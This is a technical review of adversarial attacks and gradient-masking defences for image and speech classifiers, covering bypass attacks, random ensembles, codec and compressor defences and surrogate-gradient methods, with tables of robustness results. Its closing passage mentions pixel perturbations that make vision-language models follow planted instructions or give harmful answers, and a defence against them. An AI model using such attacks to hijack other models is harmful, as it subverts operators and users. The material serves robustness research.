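The second bypass is a transfer attack. The attacker runs APGD, AutoAttack's version of PGD, on the classifier without the front end, then feeds the resulting images to the full model.

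Both attacks follow the bare classifier's gradient and use the front end only to score the result. Leaving the defence out of both the forward and backward passes did not work against PixelDefend, but it works here because this front end changes the image far less.

### Accuracy under each attack

The budget was 8/255 for the two CIFAR collections and 4/255 for ImageNet. Standard PGD took 50 steps from each of five starting points, and the PGD bypass took ten steps from each of five. Zero-order PGD, which estimates gradients from pairs of queries, took ten steps from one starting point. The table gives the percentage of images that single models with the front end classified correctly, with 99% confidence intervals.

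| Images and classifier | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack's gradient attacks | Square | Zero-order PGD | PGD bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 91 ± 3 | 88 ± 4 | 75 ± 5 | 1 ± 1 | 5 ± 2 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT | 97 ± 2 | 96 ± 2 | 85 ± 4 | 1 ± 2 | 10 ± 3 | 0 ± 1 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 68 ± 5 | 65 ± 5 | 48 ± 6 | 2 ± 1 | 4 ± 2 | 0 ± 1 |
| CIFAR-100, ViT | 84 ± 5 | 80 ± 5 | 59 ± 6 | 3 ± 2 | 8 ± 4 | 1 ± 1 |
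| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 70 ± 8 | 68 ± 9 | 28 ± 8 | 2 ± 3 | 23 ± 8 | 0 |
| ImageNet, ViT | 82 ± 8 | 79 ± 8 | 48 ± 9 | 21 ± 8 | 62 ± 9 | 0 |

The samples were small, with 500 images for each CIFAR collection and 200 for ImageNet, because AutoAttack takes a lot of computation. The entries of plain 0 have no interval because the model misclassified every attacked image. If the true accuracy were above about 0.9%, the chance of zero correct answers out of 500 would be less than 1%. For 200 images, the corresponding accuracy is 2.3%. Sampling error therefore can't plausibly explain the gap between 88% and 0%.

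Without the front end, standard PGD reduces all six classifiers to 1% accuracy or less, so a component that barely changes the image appears to add between 65 and 96 percentage points of robustness. But Square, which doesn't use gradients, reduces the plain ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 to 1% with or without the front end. On ImageNet, zero-order PGD, which uses only estimated gradients, leaves the ViT at 60% without the front end and 62% with it. The 62% is weak evidence about the defence because the attack is nearly as weak against the undefended classifier. An ImageNet image at this resolution has about 150,000 values, and ten steps with estimated gradients make little progress.

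AutoAttack's gradient attacks did better than plain PGD, especially on ImageNet, but they still overestimated the models' robust accuracy by a good deal. These attacks include FAB-T, which its designers had described as resistant to gradient masking. For a single model, the full AutoAttack package would have caught most of the problem, but only because it includes Square.

### Evidence that the gradient is misleading

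Boytsov and colleagues attribute the results to gradient masking. The most direct evidence is that the bypasses succeed. The researchers also point out that accuracy falls too slowly as the budget grows, and that query attacks beat gradient attacks, when the reverse is normal. For comparison, they ran standard and zero-order PGD on three ResNets with ordinary adversarial training and no front end, using 2,000 CIFAR-10 images. Standard PGD was the stronger attack on all three. For example, it reduced ResNet-18's accuracy to 42%, while zero-order PGD reduced it to 53%.

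They also checked for numerical faults by recording a ResNet-152 classifier's gradients during 50 steps of PGD on 500 images from each collection, with and without the front end. No gradient was infinite or undefined, and only 10% to 30% of the values were smaller than 0.01 in absolute value. With the front end, though, the distribution was more skewed, and its extreme values were 10 to 100 times larger.

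So PGD was receiving large gradients that pointed it in the wrong direction. The formula for ∇ₓL suggests why. Its first term is the classifier's own gradient, and the bypasses show that this gradient, taken at x, is enough to break the model. The second term, which comes from the slope of the correction r, must be outweighing the first.

### How a function can stay near the identity with the wrong slope

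It may seem odd that a correction too small to matter to the classifier can ruin the gradient. But a small function can have a steep slope if it wiggles fast enough. Take a made-up front end that treats each pixel value separately:

g(x) = x − 0.002 · sin(1000x)

The output is never more than 0.002 from the input, about half a colour step. The slope is 1 − 2·cos(1000x), which swings between −1 and 3. The skip connection contributes the 1, and the correction contributes the −2·cos(1000x). The slope is negative for a third of all pixel values, so an attacker who follows it there moves the pixel the wrong way.

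Suppose the classifier's loss rises with the cleaned value, and the pixel starts at 0.2011, where the slope of g is −1. PGD with a step of 2/255 lowers the pixel to 0.1932. The slope there is about 0.98, so the next step raises it back to 0.2011. After fifty steps, the pixel is still alternating between these two values, neither of them higher than where it started. Starting elsewhere only delays this, because with a fixed step size, as soon as PGD climbs to a value with a negative slope, it steps back to the previous value and repeats the two steps forever.

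A bypass that assumes a slope of 1 raises the pixel by the full 8/255 in four steps, and the front end passes nearly all of that increase to the classifier. Query attacks also work, for a similar reason. If zero-order PGD moves the pixel 0.01 up and 0.01 down and compares the two outputs, its estimate of the slope stays between 0.8 and 1.2 despite the wiggle.

The one-pixel formula is only an illustration. Boytsov and colleagues document the masking but don't establish its cause, and a real DnCNN mixes neighbouring pixels in ways the formula can't show. The training objective offers a plausible explanation. Adversarial training is meant to make the model resist the worst permitted change, but in practice it uses the change PGD finds. A front end that makes PGD fail lowers the training loss just as well as one that makes the model robust, and for a small network in front of a frozen classifier,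 the first may be much easier to learn. If so, adversarial training's good record against gradient masking depends on which parts of the model are trained.

### Random choice among three models

The Square attack had shown that the single models were vulnerable, so Boytsov and colleagues tested the effect of adding randomness. They trained three models, each with its own front end, and the system picked one at random each time it made a prediction or returned a gradient.

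| Three models, one chosen at random | Clean | PGD | Square | AutoAttack for random models, plus Square | PGD bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, no front end | 92 ± 3 | 2 ± 2 | 76 ± 5 | not run | not run |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, front end | 91 ± 4 | 89 ± 4 | 74 ± 5 | 70 ± 6 | 3 ± 2 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT, front end | 96 ± 2 | 96 ± 2 | 81 ± 4 | 74 ± 5 | 1 ± 1 |
| ImageNet, ViT, front end | 82 ± 8 | 80 ± 7 | 69 ± 9 | 63 ± 9 | 0 |

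In the first row, three plain classifiers with no front end score 76% against Square, while a single one scored 1%. The random choice alone is therefore enough to defeat the attack.

This happens because Square keeps a new patch only when the measured lead of the true class falls. Suppose the three models give leads of 3, 2 and 1 for the same image, and a good patch would lower each lead by 0.1. If the third model was used last time, the lead to beat is 1. The good patch beats it only if the third model is used again, which happens one time in three. Otherwise the lead is 1.9 or 2.9 and Square rejects the patch. Earlier in the search, when the lead to beat was 3, a bad patch that raises every lead by 0.1 would be accepted two times in three. Leads differ much more between models than between patches, so the lead to beat ends up reflecting the luckiest choice of model so far.

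PGD doesn't compare successive outputs, so the random choice has little effect on it. It reduced the three plain ResNet-18 classifiers to 2% accuracy, even without averaging gradients over the random choice. Boytsov and colleagues, who had not expected this, found that models of the same design tend to share adversarial examples, so a step that works against one usually works against all three.

AutoAttack contains only gradient attacks, which the front end blocks, and query attacks, which the random choice blocks. Its version for randomised models is even weaker, because it uses only APGD with averaged gradients, the kind of attack that the front end already defeats. The package recommends this version when it detects randomness, and prints a warning that is easy to miss. Boytsov and colleagues added Square, a query attack, themselves. They mention that they once ran AutoAttack on a randomised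 defence without knowing it could fail. A model can also be randomised by accident. If it is left in training mode, it keeps switching off neurons at random and behaves much like one of these ensembles.

On ImageNet, three plain ResNet-18 classifiers together kept only 2% accuracy against the Square attack, no better than one alone, while three with front ends kept 48%. We would expect this if the plain classifiers were nearly identical and only the front ends made them differ.

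AutoAttack can break random ensembles that lack the front ends. Boytsov and colleagues built ensembles from three different designs (a ResNet-152, a wide ResNet and a ViT), using ordinary adversarial training and no front ends. With training at a budget of 2/255, the three models averaged 30% accuracy under PGD when attacked one at a time. Attacked as a random ensemble, they appeared to keep 64%, so PGD is less effective when the models differ from one another. AutoAttack, which averages its gradients, lowered the figure to 29%. The inflated scores of the front-end ensembles therefore depend on both the front ends and the random ensembling.

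### A robust classifier behind the front end

The ensembles scored highest under AutoAttack when the frozen classifier had been adversarially trained. Boytsov and colleagues tested three such classifiers, each trained at a different perturbation budget, on 500 CIFAR-10 images attacked at 8/255. The Square figures here show the accuracy left after the whole sequence of attacks, and the last column uses the transfer bypass.

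| Model | Training budget | Clean | AutoAttack's gradient attacks | With Square added | Transfer bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 2/255 | 95.2% | 92.4% | 41.0% | 15.2% |
| Single | 4/255 | 92.2% | 90.6% | 56.4% | 32.6% |
| Single | 8/255 | 84.8% | 82.6% | 60.8% | 43.6% |
| Random choice of three | 2/255 | 94.4% | 92.4% | 90.8% | 18.2% |
| Random choice of three | 4/255 | 92.2% | 90.6% | 89.0% | 35.6% |
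| Random choice of three | 8/255 | 84.8% | 82.2% | 80.2% | 45.2% |

An ensemble with 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack has a true robust accuracy of at most about 18%. AutoAttack also ranks the three ensembles in exactly the wrong order, with the one trained at the smallest budget first, though it comes last under the bypass. When the gradients are masked, accuracy under attack mostly follows clean accuracy, which is highest for the classifier that gave up the least clean accuracy for robustness.

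Boytsov and colleagues report the two headline figures with 99% intervals, as 90.8 ± 2.5% and 18.2 ± 3.6%. For 500 images, these widths are closer to 95% intervals, and 99% intervals would be roughly ±3.3 and ±4.4. The conclusion is the same either way because the two figures are more than 70 points apart.

For comparison, the best CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench at the time reached 71.1%, and its designers needed extra training data to achieve that. Even the ensembles built on non-robust classifiers scored higher, with 74% under AutoAttack and no loss of clean accuracy. RobustBench doesn't accept randomised models, so these ensembles could not have appeared on the leaderboard, but a designer could still run AutoAttack independently and publish the result.

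### Random ensembles as a practical defence

The published paper closes by discussing whether randomised ensembling could serve as a practical defence. Its measurements don't support using it against a white-box attacker, since the bypass leaves ensembles of ordinary classifiers with almost no accuracy. But the CIFAR-10 ensembles kept more than half their accuracy under Square and zero-order PGD, two attacks that only send queries. That might be enough for a company that offers its model through an online service.

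The protection might not last, because an attacker who knows about the randomness can repeat a query. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026), which proposes a defence against query attacks, rejects a randomised version of its own method for this reason. The attacker could repeat a query until two different answers appeared, work out which was which, and then optimise against the informative one. More lopsided probabilities would slow this down but not prevent it. The same approach should work on three models chosen at random. If the choice is uniform, it takes five and a half queries on average to see all three answers, after which the attacker can compare answers from the same model. The defence would then have increased the number of queries the attack needs by a modest multiple.

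The transfer bypass is also a concern because the attacker needs access only to the bare classifier, not to the front end. If a defender puts a private front end on a classifier downloaded from the internet, an attacker can download the same classifier and compute the useful gradient. Choosing randomly among several front ends doesn't help if they all use that classifier.

*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* reaches a similar conclusion about adversarially robust random ensembles. It shows that the usual PGD-based attacks misjudge their robustness, and it circumvents the ensembles' defence with an attack designed for them. It also warns against simply reusing an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defence, since each new defence may need its own.

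Attackers can also make mistakes. "Ensemble everything everywhere" is a defence that combines predictions from several layers of a network at several noisy resolutions. It had withstood several strong attacks, and attacks on it produced changes that looked to people like the target class, which many would take as a sign that its gradients were not masked. *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024) concluded that it was not robust. A reply, *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, then found that the attack code had allowed changes of up to 160/255, twenty times the stated budget. When the limit was enforced, the defence kept some robustness. Scoring an attack on the intact model rules out one kind of false success, but the altered image must also be within the budget for the success to count.

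### Earlier shortcuts through ordinary networks

Attackers had already been rerouting gradients inside undefended networks for some years, for other purposes. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020) did this in *Skip Connections Matter* to make adversarial examples that transfer better between networks. An attack that follows one network's exact gradient tends to exploit that network's quirks, so the resulting image often fails to fool a different network.

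They worked with ResNets, in which every block has the same form as the DnCNN front end: it passes its input along and adds a correction. On the way back, the gradient can go through the skip connection or through the module that computes the correction. Their Skip Gradient Method multiplies the module's share by a decay factor γ. Where the exact gradient would use I + R for a block (I being the identity matrix and R the derivatives of the module), the method uses

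I + γR, with γ between 0 and 1

A ResNet has many blocks in a row, so multiplying these factors out gives a sum over every route back to the pixels. A route through k modules has weight γᵏ. With γ = 0.5, a route through four modules counts for one-sixteenth as much as it would in the exact gradient, while a route that uses only skip connections keeps its full weight.

*Skip Connections Matter* tests the method against ten target networks and reports better transfer in almost all cases, including to networks trained for robustness. The target doesn't need to have skip connections. A follow-up, *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"* (2024), begins with a small experiment that takes adversarial images made on a ResNet-18 and tests them on VGG19, which has no skip connections.

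Setting γ to zero in the DnCNN front end removes the second term of its gradient and leaves only the classifier's gradient, which is the ordinary straight-through bypass. Wu and colleagues used the same technique to make an attack less specific to its source model, accepting a less accurate gradient in return. Against a masked front end, the discarded term only hindered the attack.

Yu, Gao and Xu (2021), in *LAFEAT*, took a shortcut at the other end of the network. Their attack draws part of its gradient from a layer in the middle, so that part never passes through the last layers. It works as follows:

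1. Freeze the target model, and train a small extra classifier on the output of each block. It averages each feature over the image and applies a single layer of weights.
2. Choose a block to attack along with the final output. The second-to-last was usually the weakest.
3. Blend the scores from the extra classifier and the real output, after dividing each set by the true class's lead, and run a PGD-like attack on the loss of the blend.
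4. Once the extra classifier is wrong, ignore it and attack the real output alone.
5. Score the finished image on the original model, without the extra classifiers.

Yu and colleagues reasoned that a model's loss can look flat from the input while its internal features still change sharply. In a first experiment, they attacked a single internal block in each of seven supposedly robust models with 100 steps, ignoring the final output. Images made by attacking an early block often fooled the whole model.

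*Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of adversarial attacks, calls LAFEAT a "significant breakthrough", but its gain is large only in comparison with PGD. One adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model had a claimed robust accuracy of 65.04%. Its accuracy was 62.55% under PGD, 56.29% under AutoAttack and 56.13% under LAFEAT. Across eleven such models, LAFEAT's lead over AutoAttack was between 0.06 and 0.16 percentage points, though it used less computation, with at most 6,000 passes through the model for each image compared with AutoAttack's 8,300. These models' gradients already worked reasonably well, so there was little hidden weakness for a shortcut to find.

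LAFEAT alone would not get past the DnCNN front end. Its extra gradient starts from a layer inside the classifier and must still pass back through the front end, which masks it, to reach the pixels.

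## Smooth substitutes for codebooks, compressors and hard choices

In most of the shortcuts so far, the attacker treats the blocked component as if it returned its input unchanged. This works well for rounding, or for a front end that barely alters the image. It works less well for a codebook, which may replace a vector with another some distance from it, or for a compressor, which may redraw the whole image. In those cases the attacker needs a surrogate that behaves more like the component itself.

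### How a codebook blocks the gradient

Vector quantisation is rounding applied to whole vectors. The model keeps a list of vectors, the codebook, and replaces each vector r that it computes with the nearest entry, or codeword:

Q(r) = the codeword e that minimises ‖r − e‖

The codebook divides the space into regions, one for each codeword, and every vector in a region produces the same output. As with rounding, the derivative is therefore zero inside each region and undefined at the borders.

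Compressors usually place the codebook between an encoder, which turns the input into vectors, and a decoder, which rebuilds the input from codewords. Many use several codebooks in a row, a scheme called residual vector quantisation. The first codebook approximates the encoder's output r₁, and each later one approximates whatever the previous ones left over:

qₖ = Qₖ(rₖ), rₖ₊₁ = rₖ − qₖ

The decoder receives the sum of all the qₖ. More codebooks (a greater depth) give a more faithful copy.

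Engineers who train these models face the same zero gradient as an attacker, and they usually avoid it with the straight-through estimator, which copies the gradient at the codeword back to r. *Restructuring Vector Quantization with the Rotation Trick* (Fifty, Junkins and colleagues, 2024) points out that every vector in a region then receives the same gradient, whether it lies next to its codeword or at the border. The paper's alternative rotates and rescales the gradient according to where r lies relative to its codeword. In one image model, this raised the share of the codebook in use from 2% to 27%.

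An attacker needs something that neither method provides, which is the position of the *other* codewords. The output changes only when r crosses into another region, so the useful direction is the one that leads to a more damaging codeword. A softmax over the distances supplies it. Each codeword eⱼ gets a weight

wⱼ(r) = exp(−‖r − eⱼ‖²/τ) / Σₗ exp(−‖r − eₗ‖²/τ)

and the soft quantiser returns the weighted average, Σⱼ wⱼ(r)·eⱼ. The temperature τ sets how sharply the weights favour the nearest codeword. As τ approaches zero, the nearest one takes all the weight and the soft quantiser turns into the hard one.

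### Two codewords at two temperatures

Suppose the codebook contains only A = (0, 0) and B = (1, 1), and the attacker can change the vector r directly rather than through an encoder. The vector starts at (0.3, 0.3), and the attacker may change each coordinate by up to 0.25. The two regions meet where the coordinates add up to 1, so r quantises to A at first. The loss is 3v₁ − v₂, where v is the quantised vector. It is 0 at A and 2 at B, so the attacker wants to reach B.

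With the identity as surrogate, the gradient is (3, −1). PGD uses only the signs of the gradient, so it raises the first coordinate and lowers the second by the same amount. Their sum stays at 0.6 no matter how many steps PGD takes. The attack ends at (0.55, 0.05), still in A's region, although it could have reached B's.

For the soft quantiser, with w as the weight of B and g as the gradient at the decoder's input, the chain rule gives

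∇ᵣL = (2/τ) · w(1 − w) · [(B − A)·g] · (B − A)

This gradient always lies along the line between the two codewords. The term in square brackets is 3 − 1 = 2, which is positive because moving to B raises the loss, so both coordinates increase. Three steps of 0.08 take r to (0.54, 0.54), which the real codebook replaces with B.

The temperature affects how strong this signal is and how far the soft output is from the real output, which is (0, 0) in every row below.

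| Vector r | τ | Weight of B | Soft output | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.30, 0.30) | 1 | 0.31 | (0.31, 0.31) | (0.86, 0.86) |
| (0.30, 0.30) | 0.1 | 0.0003 | (0.0003, 0.0003) | (0.013, 0.013) |
| (0.48, 0.48) | 1 | 0.48 | (0.48, 0.48) | (1.00, 1.00) |
| (0.48, 0.48) | 0.1 | 0.31 | (0.31, 0.31) | (8.56, 8.56) |

At τ = 1 the gradient is useful everywhere, but the decoder receives blends of codewords that the real codebook never produces. At τ = 0.1 the output is almost right at the starting point, but the gradient there is 64 times smaller, and nearly all of the signal is near the border. PGD can work regardless of the gradient's size in this small example, but in a real codec each audio sample influences several vectors, and those far from a border would contribute almost nothing.

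Lowering the softmax temperature τ further eventually recreates the original problem. If B's squared distance exceeded A's by 11, its weight at τ = 0.1 would be about e⁻¹¹⁰, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. Attackers therefore tend to start with a high temperature and lower it as the attack proceeds. No single schedule suits every codebook, because doubling the length of every vector quadruples the squared distances, which has the same effect as dividing τ by four.

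### Neural audio codecs in front of a speech recogniser

*Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan, 2026) tests how much the choice of surrogate matters. The defended model passes a recording through a neural codec, which compresses and rebuilds it, and then through a speech recogniser. The experiments used three codecs (EnCodec, DAC and Mimi) at depths from 2 to 32 codebooks, and two recognisers (Whisper and wav2vec 2.0).

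Their measure is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words spoken. It can exceed 100% if the recogniser outputs enough extra words. A higher rate is better for the attacker, unlike a higher robust accuracy. The budget ε limits the change to each audio sample, on a scale where the loudest sample is 1.

All three attacks take 100 sign steps and differ only in how they compute the gradient:

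- PGD ignores the codec and attacks the recogniser alone.
- BPDA with EOT uses the identity as its substitute for the codec, and averages over eight copies of the recording with a little random noise added, to smooth out the jumps between codewords.
- SoftVQ-PGD replaces every codebook with the soft version and lowers τ from about 1.0 to 0.1 during the attack.

Prescott and colleagues score all three on the real codec. Without a codec, Whisper's word error rate is 5.25% on clean speech, 5.51% with random noise at ε = 0.005, and 76.78% under PGD at the same budget.

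The next table shows Whisper's word error rates, in per cent, for the first two attacks. EnCodec and DAC use 6 codebooks here and Mimi uses 32, so all three have a similar bitrate. MP3 and Opus are conventional compressors. The row without a codec uses PGD throughout.

| Defence | PGD, ε = 0.001 | BPDA with EOT, ε = 0.005 | BPDA with EOT, ε = 0.01 | BPDA with EOT, ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
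| None | 38.5 | 76.8 | 82.1 | 95.5 |
| MP3 | 19.6 | 59.2 | 104.7 | 107.5 |
| Opus | 19.2 | 21.9 | 32.6 | 55.1 |
| EnCodec | 10.5 | 7.1 | 11.2 | 24.7 |
| DAC | 11.1 | 7.0 | 8.7 | 16.1 |
| Mimi | 8.9 | 7.0 | 10.8 | 23.2 |

PGD does more damage to the neural codecs than BPDA does, even though only BPDA takes the codec into account and its budget is five times PGD's 0.001. With EnCodec, for example, the error rate is 10.5% under PGD and 7.1% under BPDA. (The BPDA figures come from 500 of the 1,000 recordings in the PGD test, but the gap is larger than the sampling error.) An attacker who knows the defence could always ignore it, so the BPDA figures look excellent but can't be close to the worst case. BPDA hurts MP3 far more, so some of the neural codecs' apparent lead over MP3 may reflect how poorly the identity approximates them.

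The attack's loss followed the same pattern, rising only modestly under BPDA, even at larger budgets, and much further under SoftVQ-PGD. In small trials of 50 recordings, changing the number of noisy copies, the noise level or the number of steps didn't alter this pattern, which suggests that BPDA lacked a good direction rather than computing time.

#### How the best depth disappears

Under PGD, the word error rate often falls and then rises as codebooks are added, because a codec with very few garbles the speech and one with many preserves the attacker's changes too. An engineer who trusted these curves would choose an intermediate number of codebooks, where the codec seems to discard the attack and keep the words.

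SoftVQ-PGD removes most of that advantage. At ε = 0.005, it produces much higher word error rates than the other two attacks at shallow and intermediate depths. Across budgets, its curves often flatten or fall as codebooks are added, though DAC with Whisper is an exception. This is probably because PGD's changes are not designed to survive compression, so a coarse codec happens to remove many of them. SoftVQ-PGD searches for changes that survive, so a coarse codec offers less protection against it while still degrading the speech.

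Prescott and colleagues used one untuned temperature schedule for all codecs and depths. They caution that its effective sharpness varies between configurations and that their results are not worst-case estimates. Both cautions apply to the new curves as well as the old. Later codebooks handle smaller residuals, so the distances between vectors may be smaller there, and the same temperature τ would then blend the codewords more heavily. The attack may therefore be weaker at greater depths, and some of the fall in the error rate could be due to the surrogate. The experiment supports rejecting the middle depth as a safe choice much more strongly than it supports preferring a deep one.

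The comparison also changes two things at once. BPDA skips the whole codec on the backward pass, including the encoder and decoder, which have usable derivatives. SoftVQ-PGD differentiates through the encoder and decoder and uses a softmax only for the codebooks. An attack that used the real derivatives of the encoder and decoder but treated the codebooks as the identity on the backward pass would show how much of the gain comes from the softmax.

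SoftVQ-PGD also departs from earlier practice by using the soft codebooks on the forward pass as well as the backward pass. Athalye and colleagues had found that attacks were much weaker with a smooth substitute on the forward pass than with the real component. Gradually lowering the softmax temperature reduces the mismatch by bringing the soft codec closer to the real one. An attacker could also combine the two methods, using the real codewords on the forward pass and the softmax gradient on the backward pass.

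### Training a network to imitate a compressor

To use a softmax, the attacker must know the codebook and write a formula for its soft version. A more general approach is to train a network to reproduce the defence's outputs from its inputs. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) did this in *Keep It Real* for defences that compress and rebuild an ImageNet photograph before classifying it.

Their surrogate was a U-Net, a network that shrinks an image to a compact representation and expands it again, with links that carry detail across. They trained it for 20 epochs to minimise the average absolute difference between its output and the compressor's. They fed it each batch of photographs four times, once clean and three times with added noise, so that it would also learn to imitate the compressor on altered images. The attack is ordinary BPDA with the U-Net as the substitute.

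The table shows a ResNet-50 classifier's accuracy, in per cent, at ε = 4/255. The third column is for PGD on the classifier alone. The fourth is for an attack that also differentiates through the compressor, using a smooth version of JPEG because JPEG's rounding step has no useful gradient.

| Compressor | Clean | Classifier alone | Through the compressor | Identity BPDA | U-Net BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
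| Hyperprior | 78.7 | 48.8 | 78.8 | 10.9 | 1.0 |
| HiFiC | 61.5 | 59.5 | 11.8 | 44.7 | 24.0 |
| JPEG | 70.3 | 65.7 | 8.7 | 18.7 | 5.2 |
| ELIC | 60.0 | 58.8 | 16.4 | 40.0 | 18.0 |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.0 | 44.9 | 16.3 | 39.4 | 29.0 |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7 | 59.8 | 35.9 | 56.4 | 47.6 |

Hyperprior, a learned compressor, seems immune to an attack through its own derivatives. When Räber and colleagues replaced those derivatives with random numbers and ran 400 steps, accuracy was 79.2%, about the same as the 78.9% with the real ones. The real gradient therefore helped the attacker no more than noise did. Attacking through the U-Net instead reduced accuracy to 1%.

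The U-Net gives a better gradient than the compressor it imitates. It learns only the compressor's outputs, and fitting them over many slightly different images probably smooths out the small-scale wiggles that spoil the exact derivative. A perfect copy would reproduce those wiggles, so its gradient would be useless too. As with rounding, the attacker needs the average slope over the distance the attack will move the image.

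The U-Net's advantage over the identity is harder to measure. Räber and colleagues list 100 attack steps for the U-Net but only 10 for the identity and standard PGD, so part of the fall from 10.9% to 1.0% may come from the extra steps. Either attack is enough to discredit Hyperprior. Hyperprior changes photographs so little that even attacks made on the bare classifier partly work against the defended one, and the identity is a reasonable substitute for it.

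#### The compressors that held up better

The other compressors lose more detail, and the identity works poorly as a substitute for them. Some also invent detail because they are trained for realism, meaning that their outputs as a group should be statistically hard to tell from natural photographs. Such a compressor may discard the exact texture of a tree's leaves and replace it with a plausible new one. HiFiC is a realism-trained relative of Hyperprior, and CRDR has a setting that controls realism.

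High-realism CRDR kept 35.9% accuracy, and attacks through both surrogates were weaker than attacks through its real gradient. Räber and colleagues conclude that realism itself makes these defences hard to attack, and that gradient masking doesn't explain the result. Their best evidence is that increasing realism in the same compressor raises robust accuracy without making the loss surface rougher. The standard deviation of the loss around an attacked image was 0.33 at low realism and 0.32 at high realism, compared with 0.05 for the bare classifier.

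The 35.9%, however, comes from a ten-step attack. With 400 steps, the accuracy of high-realism CRDR fell to 19.2% at 4/255 and 6.5% at 8/255, while the low-realism version fell to 7.7% and 1.5%. Realism still helps, but some of the remaining gap reflects clean accuracy, which is 62% for the high-realism version and 46% for the low-realism one. Of the images they classified correctly before the attack, the two kept 31% and 17% at 4/255.

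The unequal step counts also undermine one of the paper's arguments. At 16/255, the U-Net attack reduced high-realism CRDR to 8.0%, while PGD through the compressor left 13.9%. Räber and colleagues suggest that the true gradient becomes masked at such large budgets. But in their longer runs, PGD reaches 2.5% after 100 steps, the same step count they list for the U-Net attack, so a simpler explanation is that the original PGD attack was too short. Some masking may still occur at either CRDR setting, since both have loss surfaces about six times rougher than the bare classifier's.

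Räber and colleagues put high-realism CRDR in front of eleven adversarially trained classifiers from RobustBench, and it made all of them less robust. One classifier's robust accuracy fell from 62.0% to 57.1% at a perturbation size of 4/255.

#### A shorter copy of the same defence

Sometimes the best surrogate is a simplified version of the defence. Earlier work reported that compressing each image many times in succession increased robustness. Räber and colleagues attacked a defence that applies 50 rounds of JPEG, using ε = 8/255. When they differentiated through all 50 rounds, accuracy was 67.9%, close to the 69.9% on clean images. When they differentiated through only one round and tested the resulting images against the full defence, accuracy fell to 7.1%. Rounds after the first change the image little, so a single round approximates all 50 well and gives a much cleaner gradient.

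#### A surrogate that couldn't learn its target

The U-Net failed against a diffusion purifier, a defence that adds noise to an image and then removes it with an image-generating model. On 100 images at ε = 8/255, accuracy was 68% before the attack and 69% after it. The purifier can produce visibly different outputs from the same input, and Räber and colleagues assume that the U-Net could not capture this variation. A network trained to minimise average error would tend to learn a single averaged output.

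The next attack differentiated through the purifier itself and reduced accuracy to about 20%, after allowing for images the model got wrong anyway. The 69% alone would have suggested a very strong defence. The attack averaged over the purifier's random choices and, to keep the computation feasible, used a version with only nine diffusion steps. It covered 64 images and took two high-end processors two days.

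### A hard class choice inside the model

Some defences contain a blocked step that is neither rounding nor compression. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, adds a second classifier whose answer depends on the first one's decisions. It processes images in batches:

1. The original final layer picks a class for every image in the batch.
2. The model averages the internal features of the images assigned to each class, which gives a prototype of that class.
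3. A small trained layer mixes this prototype with a stable one built up during training.
4. The final answer is the class whose mixed prototype is closest to the image's features.

The pick in the first step is all or nothing, so it has no useful derivative, and the prototypes jump when it flips. The model's built-in straight-through link sends the hard pick forwards and a softmax gradient backwards. Wang argues that this gradient is a poor match for the real computation, and that a direction computed before a jump may be wrong after it. Wang adds that replacing the pick with a low-temperature softmax does not make the attack easier, which is expected from the two-codeword example.

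An early version without the stable prototypes looked robust only because of this masking. The original classifier was a perfect surrogate for that version. This is expected, because each image's own features go into the prototype of the class the original classifier picked. If no other image in the batch shares that class, the prototype is identical to the image's features, and the second classifier repeats the original classifier's answer.

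#### The two surrogates and the gains that remain

For the final version, Wang devised the Mixed Surrogate Attack. One surrogate is the original classifier, because fooling it changes the prototypes. The other is a soft version of the whole model, which uses softmax probabilities instead of the hard choice on both passes. APGD attacks the surrogates, and Wang scores the resulting images on the real model. Square then attacks the real model directly.

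The table shows how robust accuracy changed, in per cent, when Wang added the module to four adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models and fine-tuned them at ε = 8/255.

| Original model | Robust accuracy before | Robust accuracy after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson | 74.1 | 76.4 | 93.7 | 91.9 |
| Wang and colleagues (2023) | 71.3 | 72.9 | 93.4 | 92.0 |
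| Cui | 67.7 | 69.8 | 92.9 | 91.8 |
| Jia | 58.0 | 63.6 | 85.3 | 82.8 |

On CIFAR-100 the gains were between 0.4 and 1.8 points, and on ImageNet, at 4/255, between 1.5 and 2.7.

The test does detect at least one false gain. When Wang removed the stable prototypes from an ImageNet model, the improvement shrank from 2.3 points to 0.1. That version would probably have looked robust under a weak attack too, since it still contains the hard choice.

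Two surrogates and Square are still not enough to establish gains this small. Wang cut the attacks from 100 steps to 40, left out FAB, and used a quarter of the CIFAR test images. Wang estimates the effect of these cuts at about half a point and treats it as harmless because every model gets the same settings. But those settings may weaken the attack more on some models than on others. Forty steps may be enough to find nearly all the adversarial examples the attack can find on an ordinary network, whose gradients work, but far from enough on one whose prototypes jump. If the attack overstated the second network's accuracy by one or two points more than the first's, most of the gains would disappear.

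The protocol also has no gradient attack that keeps the hard choice on the forward pass. Both surrogates are different models from the one under test, so adversarial examples made on them have to transfer to it. BPDA keeps the real component on the forward pass, and it erased the apparent robustness gain of MeanSparse, a RobustBench entry.

An image's class can depend on the other images in its batch, so an attacker who controls several images might use some to shift the prototypes for the rest. Square could also be less effective, because the true class's lead may change when the other images in the batch change, much like the noise that made Square fail on the random ensembles of Boytsov and colleagues. The module may well add some robustness, but the evidence for 76.4% is weaker than the evidence for the original 74.1%.

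### A soft mask that failed where the hard one worked

A smoother surrogate isn't always better. *Localize and Neutralize* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) defends models that answer questions about images. These models turn an image into a sequence of vectors called tokens, and an attacker can alter the pixels to make the model follow planted instructions or give harmful answers. The defence scores each image token by its influence on the model's internal state and sets the highest-scoring 5% to zero.

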